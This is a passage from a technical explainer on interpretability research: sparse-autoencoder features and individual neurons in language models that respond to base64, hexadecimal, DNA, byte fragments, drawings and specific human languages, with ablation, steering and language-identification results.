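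The third feature, A/1/1544, was active on some base64 strings and not others, with no obvious rule. thebasepoint (2023), a co-author of the study, described how the team worked it out. Brian Chen, another co-author, noticed that the feature responded strongly to ICAg, which encodes three spaces. He then decoded the examples on which the feature was active, and all of them turned out to be readable text, usually snippets of computer code. Lines of code often start with several spaces, which would explain why ICAg was so prominent.

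The study compares the features more cautiously. Base64 can be decoded only in groups of four characters, and an excerpt may start in the middle of a group, so the researchers searched each excerpt for the substring that decoded into the most printable ASCII characters (basic English letters, digits, punctuation marks and the space). The top examples for A/1/1544 contained substrings that decoded into ASCII text, but none of the top examples for the other two features did.

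Searching for the best substring could produce false matches. About 37% of all possible bytes are printable ASCII characters, so four random base64 characters decode into three printable ones about 5% of the time. For 16 random characters, the chance falls to about one in 150,000, so long readable stretches are very unlikely to be accidents. The same search found no such stretches for the other features. The comparison covers only the top examples, so it doesn't show how the feature behaves when it is weakly active.

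There is also a plausible reason for a model to separate the two kinds of base64. Every ASCII byte begins with a 0 bit, so the first character in each group of four must stand for a number below 32, which limits it to A to Z and a to f. A model that can identify encoded ASCII text and the start of each group can rule out half of the 64 characters at that position.

### What splitting looks like elsewhere

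Features unrelated to base64 also split. In the 512-feature run, feature A/0/341 is most active on "the" in mathematical writing and promotes words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The run with 16,384 features has narrower versions, including one for "the" in machine learning texts, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". In a still larger run, over a hundred features respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

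Bricken and colleagues traced how features change between runs by comparing their activations. For each pair of features, they took only the tokens on which the first was active and calculated the cosine similarity of the two features' strengths, which is 1 when the strengths are exactly proportional. They repeated this for the tokens on which the second was active, kept the higher figure, and linked the two features if it was above about 0.4. Some features split in the larger run, while others partly merge with their neighbours, so the links do not form a tree.

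The split features also have similar directions across the neurons. Bricken and colleagues suspect this is mainly because the features have similar effects. The base64 features for letters and digits promote nearly the same tokens, so they should produce nearly the same neuron activity. The researchers had expected evenly spaced directions, based on toy models. They now conjecture that the model has tight clusters of specific features, and that a small autoencoder returns one direction for a whole cluster.

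Their conjecture would also explain why small runs have many features that are active on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These features are odd because the model can predict what usually follows a token without them, so an MLP layer shouldn't need them. In larger runs, the "P" feature splits into many features that are active on "P" in different contexts and promote different tokens.

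A model may represent a combination of token and context, such as "the" in physics text, with its own feature because this lets it single out nouns such as "Lagrangian" that fit both. If it had one feature for "the" and another for physics, their effects would add up, raising the scores of everything that often follows "the" and everything common in physics. Bricken and colleagues think this at least partly explains the combined features, though they accept that the L1 penalty may also push the autoencoder towards them.

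### Hexadecimal and DNA

Hexadecimal is a simpler way to write bytes as text. It uses two characters for each byte, from the digits and the letters A to F, so three spaces become 202020. All 16 characters also occur in base64, but a model can predict text better if it distinguishes the two formats. If it treated a hexadecimal string as random base64, it would spread its predictions over 64 characters and put three quarters of the probability on ones that could not occur. A hexadecimal feature appears even in the 512-feature run, as A/0/119, and in the 4,096-feature run it is A/1/3817. Bricken and colleagues did not analyze it in as much detail as A/1/2357.

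The researchers studied the DNA feature, A/1/2937, in detail. It responds to long strings of the capital letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical units of DNA. Some such tokens, like "CAT", are also ordinary words, so the researchers labeled groups of at least two tokens as either DNA or not. The label's correlation with the feature's strength was 0.8, about twice the figure for base64. DNA has a more distinctive alphabet than base64, and only one feature in this run is devoted to it.

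| | Base64 letters | DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | A/1/2357 | A/1/2937 |
| Correlation with the score | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| Best-matching neuron | 470 | 67 |
| Best match in the second model | B/1/2165 | B/1/3680 |
| Correlation with that match | 0.85 | 0.92 |

All ten random examples in which the DNA feature's strength was above 6 were DNA sequences, and the tokens it promotes most are fragments such as "AGT" and "GCC". Neuron 227 has the largest weight in the feature's direction, but its top examples contain no DNA. DNA makes up only a tiny part of the text that activates neuron 67.

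The feature can also be active just before a DNA sequence starts. Biologists often write 5' in front of a sequence to mark which end of the strand comes first, as in 5'-TCT. The feature is active on the apostrophe and hyphen, which are not DNA, and removing the feature makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow. Here, "text after which DNA is likely" describes the feature better than "DNA". But the feature can also be inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence. By the end of a long sequence, it is the only feature still active.

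### Features for single bytes

Some features respond to only part of a character. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for each basic English character and two to four for most others. Written in hexadecimal, the bytes of two characters that the tokenizer divides look like this:

| Character | Script | Bytes | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ث | Arabic | D8 AB | D8 | AB |
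| ண | Tamil | E0 AE A3 | E0 AE | A3 |

The first token roughly identifies the script, and the second identifies the character. After a complete Arabic letter, the text might continue with another letter, a space or a full stop, but after D8 the only valid continuation is a byte that completes the character. This difference would explain why the main Arabic feature, A/1/3450, is separate from the feature for first tokens, A/1/3399. The Hebrew feature for first bytes, A/1/1016, is active on D7 and promotes the bytes that can complete a Hebrew letter.

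Features like these can activate each other in turn as the model writes. In Tamil, one feature is active on the first token of a character and makes second tokens more likely, and another does the reverse. The Chinese features differ slightly because many common characters have their own tokens while others are divided. One feature is active both on whole characters and on the last part of divided ones, since either can be followed by a new character. The other is active on first parts. In base64, a single feature can reactivate itself by making tokens such as "Qg" and "zA" more likely, since it is also active on those tokens.

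Bricken and colleagues compare these loops to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. They add that during training the model only learned to predict existing text and did not learn the features as a coordinated group. The loops arise because, when the model generates text, its own output becomes its next input. The examples come from the 512-feature run, and in larger runs feature splitting makes the loops more complicated.

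### A single neuron for base64

A base64 detector does not have to span many neurons. Before their work on autoencoders, Anthropic researchers had found a single neuron that appeared to respond to base64, in a one-layer model that used an activation function called SoLU (softmax linear unit) instead of the ReLU. For neuron *i*, SoLU gives

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(\mathbf{x})_i = x_i \, \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

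The fraction is large when one neuron's input is well above the others, and small when several are similar. Take a layer with four neurons. If one has an input of 2 and the rest have 0, the first neuron's output is about 1.42. If all four have an input of 1, each output is 0.25. Both sets of inputs form a vector of length 2, but the concentrated one shrinks to about 1.42 and the spread-out one to 0.5. Training therefore favors putting a feature on one neuron.

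When the base64 neuron is active, it raises the scores of random-looking mixed-case strings and lowers those of common English words. A/0/45 has a similar effect in the ReLU model. The researchers also found a neuron for hexadecimal, which separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters, such as 3, replaced in larger SoLU models. Something like splitting can therefore happen among a model's own neurons, without an autoencoder.

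The evidence for these neurons is weaker than for A/1/2357 because it relies heavily on the text that activates them most strongly. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons look monosemantic in their top examples but are polysemantic at lower activations. They also report that SoLU seems to make some neurons easier to interpret and others harder. The SoLU models also have a normalisation step that can scale small outputs back up, so features spread over many neurons may survive in weak activity. Still, the base64 neuron suggests that the number of neurons a model uses for an encoding depends on its activation function as well as the encoding.

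### The same object in drawings, code and prose

The base64 and hexadecimal features respond to a format, largely regardless of what the text contains. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic presented preliminary work on features that instead respond to the same object in several formats. They used sparse autoencoders trained on a middle layer of Claude models ranging from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, and looked at ASCII art and SVG. ASCII art arranges ordinary characters into a picture. SVG is code that describes a picture as a list of shapes, such as a yellow circle with a given centre and radius.

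One feature in Haiku 3.5 was active on the eyes of a smiley face in ASCII art and SVG, and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. The researchers had removed all comments from the drawings, so no label identified the eyes. The symbol @ did not activate the feature by itself, but it did after an underscore and a row of slashes that suggested the top of a head. In SVG, a small circle activated the feature only if the circle for the face came first. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the drawing in either format, the feature was no longer active.

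A transformer processes text in order, so it cannot use later shapes to interpret an earlier one. A human artist's drawing of a dog showed the same limitation. Its code listed the nose before the eyes, and no nose feature was active until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. Features could also activate on the wrong shape. After another dog's code was rearranged, the "mouth and lips" feature was most active on the dog's red collar.

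Some of the features also affected what the model drew. The researchers asked the base version of Sonnet 4.5, before its training as an assistant, to draw an SVG in the style of a smiley face. They steered it with a feature that normally promotes the word "smile". The face frowned at negative strength and had a straight mouth at an intermediate setting. A "cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. Features that promote a word worked better for steering than features that only respond to the object. The researchers call the first kind "motor neurons", although they are autoencoder features, not neurons.

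These results show that a feature that responds to something in prose can also respond to it in quite different notations. But the results concern drawings, so they do not establish that the eye feature would respond to the word "eye" in base64 or a cipher.

### Encodings in larger models

The detailed evidence on features for encodings comes mainly from the one small model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Many features in larger models have been labelled, but few have been tested. Neuronpedia lists features from open models with short explanations written by another language model. According to one of these explanations, a feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to long runs of base64-style characters, such as the contents of cryptographic key files. The feature is active on about 0.013% of tokens. Neuronpedia also lists a feature in the base version of the same model for hexadecimal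 strings of the kind found in cryptographic keys.

Such labels are a weak guide to what a feature responds to. On Neuronpedia, a Gemma 2 27B feature has two explanations from different labelling models, one being chunks of base64-style data and the other "computational and technical terms". A Gemma 3 12B feature has the label "base64 encoding" from one model, but its other explanation there is long identifiers that mix letters and digits, such as transaction numbers. A Gemma 2 9B feature is explained both as references to base64 and as 64-bit integer types, and these have little in common beyond the number 64. A label can also describe mentions of base64 rather than base64 text itself, as with the Llama 3.1 8B feature that Neuronpedia labels "references to base64 encoding".

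The tokens that a feature promotes are less informative in a model with many layers than in a one-layer model. A feature at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B is labeled "base64 encoding", with no score for how well the label fits. Yet Neuronpedia lists "JlcG", which looks like a piece of base64, among the tokens that the feature suppresses most. The label could be wrong, or the suppressed token could mean little, because the calculation of promoted and suppressed tokens ignores everything that later layers do with the feature.

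*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which reports preliminary work by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, compares two simple classifiers trained to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. One used autoencoder features from a middle layer, and the other used the layer's raw activity. The researchers converted a set of test prompts into other languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64. On the converted prompts, the feature-based classifier would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 96% of the time, compared with 90% for the other classifier. The gap was smaller on the original prompts. This suggests that some features keep their meaning across formats, but the result combines all the languages and encodings, so it does not show how much base64 contributed. The autoencoder had also trained on extra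 biology text, which may have helped the feature-based classifier.

*CryptoX* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct questions partly written in Morse code, together with the rules for decoding it. For each layer, the study counted the neurons whose output exceeded 7 on the rules and, separately, on the encoded words. The count for the rules rose in the early layers. When the researchers converted each layer's residual stream directly into next-token scores, the decoded words began to appear only after this rise. This order is consistent with the model processing the rules before it decodes the words. But the count does not identify any neuron or feature specific to Morse code, because the neurons it includes may also be active on other text.

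## Do larger models have features for single languages?

For larger models, there is better evidence on features for languages than on features for encodings. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) searched three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and found features that are active mainly on text in one language. Removing a language's features usually worsened the models' predictions much more in that language than in the others.

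Features that distinguish French, Spanish and Portuguese are more specific than the one-layer model's Arabic script feature, which also fires on Farsi and Urdu. The three Romance languages share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary, so a feature that separates them has to respond to more than the letters.

### A score for each feature and language

The three models are Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Deng and colleagues used two public collections of autoencoders, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which cover the residual stream at each layer. Each Llama autoencoder they chose has 32,768 features, eight for each of the stream's 4,096 coordinates.

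The researchers used text from Flores-200, a set of English sentences translated into 200 languages. They chose ten languages: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Because the sentences mean the same thing in every language, a feature active in only one language is probably responding to the language rather than the topic. Ordinary web text would not support this inference, because its Thai and French pages may cover different subjects.

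For feature *s* and language *L*, the score is

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

Here $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's mean activation over the tokens in language *L*, and $\gamma_s^L$ is the average of its mean activations in the other nine languages. The researchers used the first 100 sentences in each language.

Feature 13788 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B shows how the score works:

| Language | Mean activation |
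|---|---|
| Chinese | 16.51 |
| Japanese | 4.69 |
| Korean | 2.49 |
| Thai | 1.98 |
| Vietnamese | 0.52 |
| Arabic | 0.18 |
| English, Spanish, French, Portuguese | 0.00 each |

The nine means below the one for Chinese average about 1.1, so the feature's score for Chinese is about 15.4. Its score is only 2.3 for Japanese and slightly below zero for Korean. Within each layer, Deng and colleagues ranked all the features by their score for each language and treated the top ones as specific to that language.

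Even this highlighted feature is not exclusive to Chinese. Japanese borrows many of its characters from Chinese, which may account for some of the mean activation of 4.69 on Japanese, but modern Korean text contains few of these characters and Thai text contains none. The means also don't show whether the feature is weakly active on most Japanese tokens or strongly active on a few.

Because the score is a difference and not a ratio, it rewards strong activations as well as selective ones. A feature with a mean of 100 on Chinese and 80 on every other language would score 20 and outrank feature 13788. The score also barely penalises a feature shared by two languages. A feature with a mean of 10 on both French and Spanish and zero on the rest would score 10 − 10/9, or about 8.9, for each, while one with a mean of 10 on French alone would score 10. Later projects on controlling a model's language,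 including *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) and the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), still use the same basic comparison.

### How many features each language has

Deng and colleagues conclude that one feature is usually enough to capture a language. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, they compared the four highest-scoring features for each language with an arbitrary one, feature 2000, whose score was too small to see on their chart. In most languages the top feature scored far above the second, and the scores kept falling quickly after that, though some languages had a second feature with a substantial score. This drop is more informative than a high rank alone, since some feature has to rank first. The pattern was similar at four depths in each of the three models, from the first layer to the last. The researchers left English out of their later analyses because it dominates the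 training data of most models and often behaves differently.

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found a similar result in Llama 3.1 8B using a selection method that doesn't compare languages. They took 100 sentences in one language and kept the features that were active somewhere in every sentence. They then made 100 sequences of random tokens and discarded every feature that was also active in all of those. This was meant to remove features for punctuation, spacing and other general properties of text, which random tokens should still activate even though they belong to no language. Nearly all the candidates were removed, typically leaving fewer than five features for each of the five languages they analysed (English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese).

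For each language except English, one of the remaining features was much more active than the rest on that language and almost inactive on the other four. The top English feature was barely active even on English. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model's general concepts are entangled with English, which would make it hard for an autoencoder to separate the two.

The count of "fewer than five" includes only broad features. This method would miss a feature for French legal vocabulary, or for one letter of an alphabet, because it would not be active in every one of 100 varied sentences. The one-layer model had several features for parts of Arabic script, and these results don't rule out similar features in Llama. The two studies support the claim that a language has one or two features that are active across most kinds of text in it.

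### Context as well as vocabulary

A feature that scores high for Spanish could just detect Spanish words. Deng and colleagues tested this with code-switching, the mixing of languages within one text. They had GPT-4o write five simple sentences in each language, each ending in a noun, and made eight variants of every sentence by replacing the noun with its equivalent in another language. For example, one English sentence ends with "gallery", and a variant of it ends with the Spanish "galería". They then measured the language features on the final noun, with and without the words before it.

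French and Korean nouns on their own barely activated the Spanish feature in any layer of Gemma 2 2B. After a Spanish opening, the same nouns activated it much more, though still less than Spanish nouns did. The Spanish opening also made the French feature less active on the French nouns and the Korean feature less active on the Korean ones. Both changes were larger in deeper layers. They were also larger for French nouns than for Korean ones, which Deng and colleagues think may be because French is similar to Spanish.

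The noun and the vector that starts its residual stream are the same in both conditions. Only the attention layers can bring in information from the earlier words. If the Spanish feature becomes active on a Korean noun, its activation must therefore come partly from those words, so the feature does not detect vocabulary alone.

Adding an opening changes the noun's position as well as the language around it, so some of the fall in the French feature might occur after any long opening. Position alone is less likely to explain why a Spanish feature turns on, and Deng and colleagues report the same pattern with Japanese and Thai openings and in the other two models. The test is small, with five sentences per language, but the effect is consistent.

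Deng and colleagues interpret the result as the model treating foreign nouns "as if they were 'Spanish tokens'". The result also fits a more modest reading, that the feature tracks which language to expect next. After one French noun in a Spanish sentence, the next word will probably be Spanish, so such a feature would stay on through the noun and help the model predict what follows. It should also be less tied to the current word in deeper layers, where the stream has to hold more of the information for predicting the next token.

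### Removing a language's direction

To find out whether the models use these features, Deng and colleagues applied directional ablation. This method removes everything that lies along a feature's direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{d}}\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

Here **x** is the residual stream vector for a token and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The product $\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ is the length of **x** along that direction. Subtracting $(\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{x})\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ from **x** leaves a vector at right angles to $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$, which the model uses for the rest of its computation.

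The ablation that Bricken and colleagues used changes nothing where the feature is off, but directional ablation can change those tokens too. In the toy example with four neurons, a Hebrew token has a dot product of 0.5 with the Arabic direction even though the Arabic detector outputs zero. Directional ablation subtracts half of the Arabic direction from that token, which lowers its dot product with the Hebrew direction from 1 to 0.75. If ablating a French direction does little harm to Korean text, then French is separate from Korean in the residual stream itself, not only after the autoencoder's cut-off.

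In each layer of each model, the researchers ablated the top two features for a language and measured the change in cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A rise of 1 means this probability has fallen to about 37% of its former value on a typical token. The loss rose far more on text in the target language than on text in the other languages, although the size of the rise varied greatly between layers.

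Wong and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, using features found with their own method. Ablating the top two features again raised the loss almost only in the target language, and generally more in later layers. English was again the exception, with almost no change in most layers.

These results show that the models rely on the directions when they predict text in the corresponding language. Deng and colleagues go slightly further and describe the effect as a loss of capabilities in one language. But a higher loss on French text could mean either that the model has lost some of its ability in French or that it retains that ability but now assigns more probability to a different language coming next. This measurement can't distinguish between the two because the loss would be high in both cases.

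In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, ablating the top two French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum of the separate effects. Deng and colleagues call the French features synergistic and conclude that every language has features related in this way, which is a strong conclusion from an effect that appears only in some layers.

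The features might be redundant, so that either one is enough to signal to later layers that the text is French. But the same pattern can arise without redundancy, because of how loss depends on probability. Suppose the model gives French tokens odds of 99 to 1, and each ablation divides those odds by 50. One ablation leaves odds of about 2 to 1, which raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.41. Both together leave odds of about 1 to 25 and a loss of 3.27. The joint rise is about four times the sum of the separate ones, even though each ablation still divides the odds by 50. The arithmetic also fits the additive results for Spanish and Japanese, at least where the ablations had small effects.

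In layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, and removing it damaged predictions in both languages. This overlap is expected because the score barely penalises a feature for being shared by two of the ten languages. A "language-specific" feature is therefore one that ranks highly for a language, but it may also respond to others. Ablating the French features had almost no effect on Japanese in any layer.

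### Language features as gates

Deng and colleagues also used the features to steer the model. An ordinary steering vector from French to Japanese is the model's mean activity on Japanese text minus its mean activity on French text. Adding it at every token pushes the model towards Japanese, but also disturbs text that was never French. The researchers therefore added the vector only at tokens where the top two French features were active.

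In one task, the model had to continue a text in a different language from the one it started in, and a separate language identifier judged whether it had done so. The researchers also measured the loss on text in the other languages, to see how much damage the steering did. They applied the plain vector at one layer and the gated vector at three consecutive layers. These are the averages over the nine languages other than English:

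| Model | Plain: success | Plain: loss on other languages | Gated: success | Gated: loss on other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.9% | 4.9 | 88.5% | 4.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.0% | 4.3 | 88.1% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 3.9 | 89.7% | 3.3 |

The gate reduced the damage in 25 of the 27 combinations of model and language and raised the success rate in 21. In some of the others, the success rate fell considerably, from 84.7% to 71.9% for Chinese in Gemma 2 2B and from 88.4% to 78.0% for Thai in Llama. The lower damage is evidence that the features respond selectively to particular languages, because a gate that opened on every language would protect none of them.

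The comparison between one layer and three may be fairer than it looks. When the researchers tried to make the model misidentify the language of a text, a different task, the plain vector worked less well as they applied it to more layers. The gated version improved with each added layer, perhaps because it made fewer changes to the residual stream.

The gate performs less well at a single layer. Wong and colleagues tested the gated and plain vectors at one layer on translation from English into twelve languages, using a prompt that did not name the target language. They multiplied the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The gated vector scored 9.0 against 15.3 for the plain one on Gemma 3 1B, and 10.8 against 23.9 on Gemma 3 4B. On Llama 3.1 8B the two were about equal, at 22.6 and 22.2. This task may put the gate at a disadvantage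 because the gate here depends on features for English, the language whose features are hardest to find.

### Limits of the evidence

A model can also hold information about language that its autoencoder's features do not capture well. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, prompted Gemma 3 4B to translate into various languages. They replaced the residual stream vector at the last token of the prompt with one from a prompt to translate into English. In the middle layers, this switched 76 to 97% of the outputs to English. The average vector from many prompts to translate into English worked as well, so the switch did not depend on the content of a particular sentence.

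They then tried to produce the same switch with autoencoder features by removing those for the original language, adding those for English, or both. They used three to seven hand-checked features per layer, and the share of English outputs stayed at its usual 0 to 5%. The autoencoder's error was only 4 to 10% of the vector's length, so poor reconstruction is not an obvious explanation. At least for the switch to English, the model has a direction that works, but none of the small sets of features they tried reproduced its effect.

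In Llama 3.1 8B, Qian and Scherrer found no feature exclusive to one language. They attribute this to the autoencoder rather than the model. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was 45 to 74% of the length of the vector it was reconstructing. Wong and colleagues did find such features in Llama, but they used a smaller autoencoder from the same collection and averaged over whole sentences instead of looking at the last token of a prompt.

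None of this work shows how many neurons a language feature spans. The autoencoders that Deng and colleagues used read the residual stream, so their decoder weights are not weights on neurons. The ablation results would look the same whether a single neuron in one MLP layer wrote most of the French direction or hundreds of neurons across many layers built it up together, with contributions from the embedding and the attention layers.

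Deng and colleagues cite superposition as a reason to distrust neuron-based methods, but they did not compare their features with any neurons. Researchers could trace a feature's direction back to neurons by taking the dot product of each earlier neuron's output weights with the direction and multiplying it by the neuron's activity on French text. They could also train autoencoders on the MLP layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for language features there with an entropy-based score.

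## Do learned features isolate a language better than single neurons?

In larger models, researchers found individual neurons for specific languages before they had language features to compare them with. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia models, open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They averaged each neuron's output over passages from the European Parliament's proceedings, then trained classifiers to recognise the language from only a few neurons, or just one. One neuron was active almost only on French text. They checked this token by token to rule out a neuron that responds only to part of the language, such as French nouns.

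Setting one French neuron's output to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French passages by 8% and barely changed it on other languages. Doing the same in the largest model raised the loss by only 0.2%. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smallest, so a single neuron may matter less there.

The one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues had no neuron dedicated to Arabic script. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a property like "this text is French" can justify a whole neuron, because it bears on every token and interference would be harmful. They also warn that it is hard to prove a neuron is monosemantic, since random samples will miss rare responses. Their French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text.

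### An entropy score for neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, searched for such neurons systematically. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. For each neuron, they divided the frequencies by their sum, which gives every language *k* a share $p_k$. The neuron's language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, is

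$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of Thai tokens, 5% of French tokens and 5% of English tokens. Its shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The Thai term is −0.8 ln 0.8, or about 0.18, and the other two are about 0.23 each, so the score is about 0.64. Equal shares would give ln 3, or about 1.10, and a neuron active in only one language would score 0.

A neuron with a low score can still respond to more than one language. A neuron that is equally active on Thai and French and never on English scores ln 2, or about 0.69, only slightly more than the 0.64 of the neuron that is active mostly on Thai. The score also does not depend on how active a neuron is overall. A neuron with frequencies of 0.4%, 0.05% and 0.05% would also score 0.64, although it would be inactive on nearly all Thai text.

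Tang and colleagues therefore combined the score with a threshold. They took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and assigned each one to every language in which it was active on a large enough share of tokens. In LLaMA-2 70B, the threshold was 51.5%, and about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons were selected. English had 836, and the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154 each. These counts total about 34,500, so the average "language-specific" neuron was assigned to about 1.5 languages.

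Switching off a language's neurons made LLaMA-2 70B worse at answering questions in that language. GPT-4 rated its answers to Chinese questions 4.30 out of 10 with all neurons on, 4.18 after the researchers switched off random neurons, and 2.46 after they switched off the Chinese neurons. But switching off the French neurons lowered the rating for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29, as well as the rating for French from 4.19 to 2.50. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same.

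Kojima and colleagues (2024) also found language-specific neurons and could control a model's output language by manipulating them. Such neurons have been less useful for cross-lingual transfer, or carrying a skill from one language to another. Mondal and colleagues (2025) reported a negative result in *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. A neuron can affect how well a model predicts Hindi text without providing a way to control how well it reasons in Hindi.

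### The same score applied to features

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues adapted LAPE to autoencoder features in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* and called the result SAE-LAPE. Their main model was Llama 3.2 1B, with a public TopK autoencoder of 131,072 features for each of its 16 MLP layers. They repeated parts of the work on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with JumpReLU autoencoders. They used 1,000 to 3,000 short examples in each of 15 languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi, Thai, Bulgarian, Russian, Turkish, Vietnamese, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

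The threshold used for neurons does not work for features, which are active far less often. Tang and colleagues set the neuron threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation frequencies. For features, that percentile is 0.07% of tokens, so the threshold would exclude almost nothing. Andrylie and colleagues instead required a feature to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language. They then assigned it to every language in which it was active at least half as often as in its top language, and kept only the features assigned to a single language.

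Under this rule, a feature active on 40% of Spanish tokens counts as specific to Spanish if it is active on 19% of Portuguese tokens, but as shared if it is active on 21%. The rule applies to each of the other languages separately, so a feature can pass while being fairly active in many of them. Most of the selected features have low entropy, but Turkish feature 97688 in layer 10 has an entropy of 2.10, out of a maximum of 2.71 for 15 languages. Equal activity in eight languages would give about the same value.

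The search found 540 language-specific features among the roughly two million in Llama 3.2 1B, or about one in 3,900. Most are in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages are concentrated in the early to middle layers, which fits the idea that the model first converts text into a form common to many languages and later converts it back. Spanish has 5 language-specific features, German 13 and Russian 26. Languages that were common in the autoencoders' training data tend to have fewer. English made up 74% of that data, and the researchers suspect that its features are narrower and so fail the frequency thresholds.

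To test whether the features are interpretable, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write an explanation of each from its 40 strongest examples. A language model then used the explanation to predict whether the feature was active in 100 other examples, half of which activated it. The median accuracy was 75% when the model judged whole sentences and 76% when it judged highlighted words, compared with 50% for guessing. Average accuracy on whole sentences ranged from 59% for English features to 86% for German ones. These scores are typical of autoencoder features, but they are low enough that many of the explanations may be only partly right.

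### Suppressing features and neurons

Andrylie and colleagues compared the features with neurons that they selected from the same model using the original LAPE method. They suppressed all of a language's features at once. At every token, they subtracted each feature's direction, scaled by a fixed fraction of that feature's maximum strength. They suppressed the neurons in the same way, using the direction that each neuron writes to the MLP layer's output.

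They measured the damage in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 28 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. These are the increases for six languages when the fraction was 0.1:

| Suppressed language | Features: same language | Features: worst other language | Neurons: same language | Neurons: worst other language |
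|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| French | 2.5 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Italian | 65.2 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Portuguese | 484.0 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Hindi | 20.8 | 27.4 | 0.5 | 20.3 |
| Spanish | 18.5 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The worst other language is usually Turkish, partly because its perplexity starts at 61.5, compared with 9.9 for Hindi. Relative to these starting values, suppressing the Hindi features triples the perplexity of Hindi and raises that of Turkish by less than half. Suppressing the Hindi neurons harms Turkish more than Hindi, raising perplexity by a third in Turkish and by 5% in Hindi.

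The advantage of features over single neurons is clearest for Portuguese. Suppressing the Portuguese features raises loss by about 2.9 on Portuguese and by at most 0.2 on any other language, while suppressing the neurons raises it by about 0.13 and at most 0.05, respectively. These figures use loss because, unlike perplexity, it is not inflated by an exponential. Suppressing the features has a larger effect, and a larger share of that effect is on Portuguese.

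But the same fraction can be a strong intervention for one set of units and a weak one for another. German gives the closest to a matched comparison, because the features and the neurons damage it about equally. The average increase across the other 14 languages is also about equal, at 0.8 for both. For French, the features damage the target language more than the neurons do and the other languages less, with an average increase across the others of 1.7 for the features and 2.3 for the neurons. So the features have a real advantage for some languages, but its size in the table partly reflects differences in intervention strength.

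Strengthening a language's features has the opposite pattern, in that it barely changes perplexity on that language but can raise it sharply on others. When the Italian features were strengthened by the same fraction, perplexity rose by 202 on French and by 114 on Spanish.

Suppressing one language's features can also reduce the model's accuracy in another language, even when it does little damage to that language's perplexity. The researchers tested Llama 3.2 1B on XWinograd, which asks a model to choose between two readings of a sentence. When they suppressed the Japanese features in all layers, at a fraction of 0.2, accuracy on the English questions fell from 81% to 52%, close to chance. Suppressing Portuguese features had the same effect, while suppressing French features had almost none. When the researchers suppressed features only in layers 3 to 13, English accuracy stayed near 81%.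 These results are evidence against calling the features isolated, but they don't show whether features or neurons isolate a language better, because the researchers did not run this test with neurons.

Strong steering can damage the text. The researchers had the model write from an empty prompt 100 times per setting while adding a language's features. Larger fractions made the target language more likely to appear, but also produced more incoherent or only partly coherent text. The bar for success was low, because a single meaningful word part from another language counted as a change of language.

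### Identifying the language of a text

In the other test, the researchers checked whether the units can recognise a text's language. For each text, they counted how often each language's features were active across all tokens and layers, and chose the language with the highest count. They did the same with neurons. They compared the results with those of fastText, a text classifier, using texts from WiLI-2018, a dataset for language identification.

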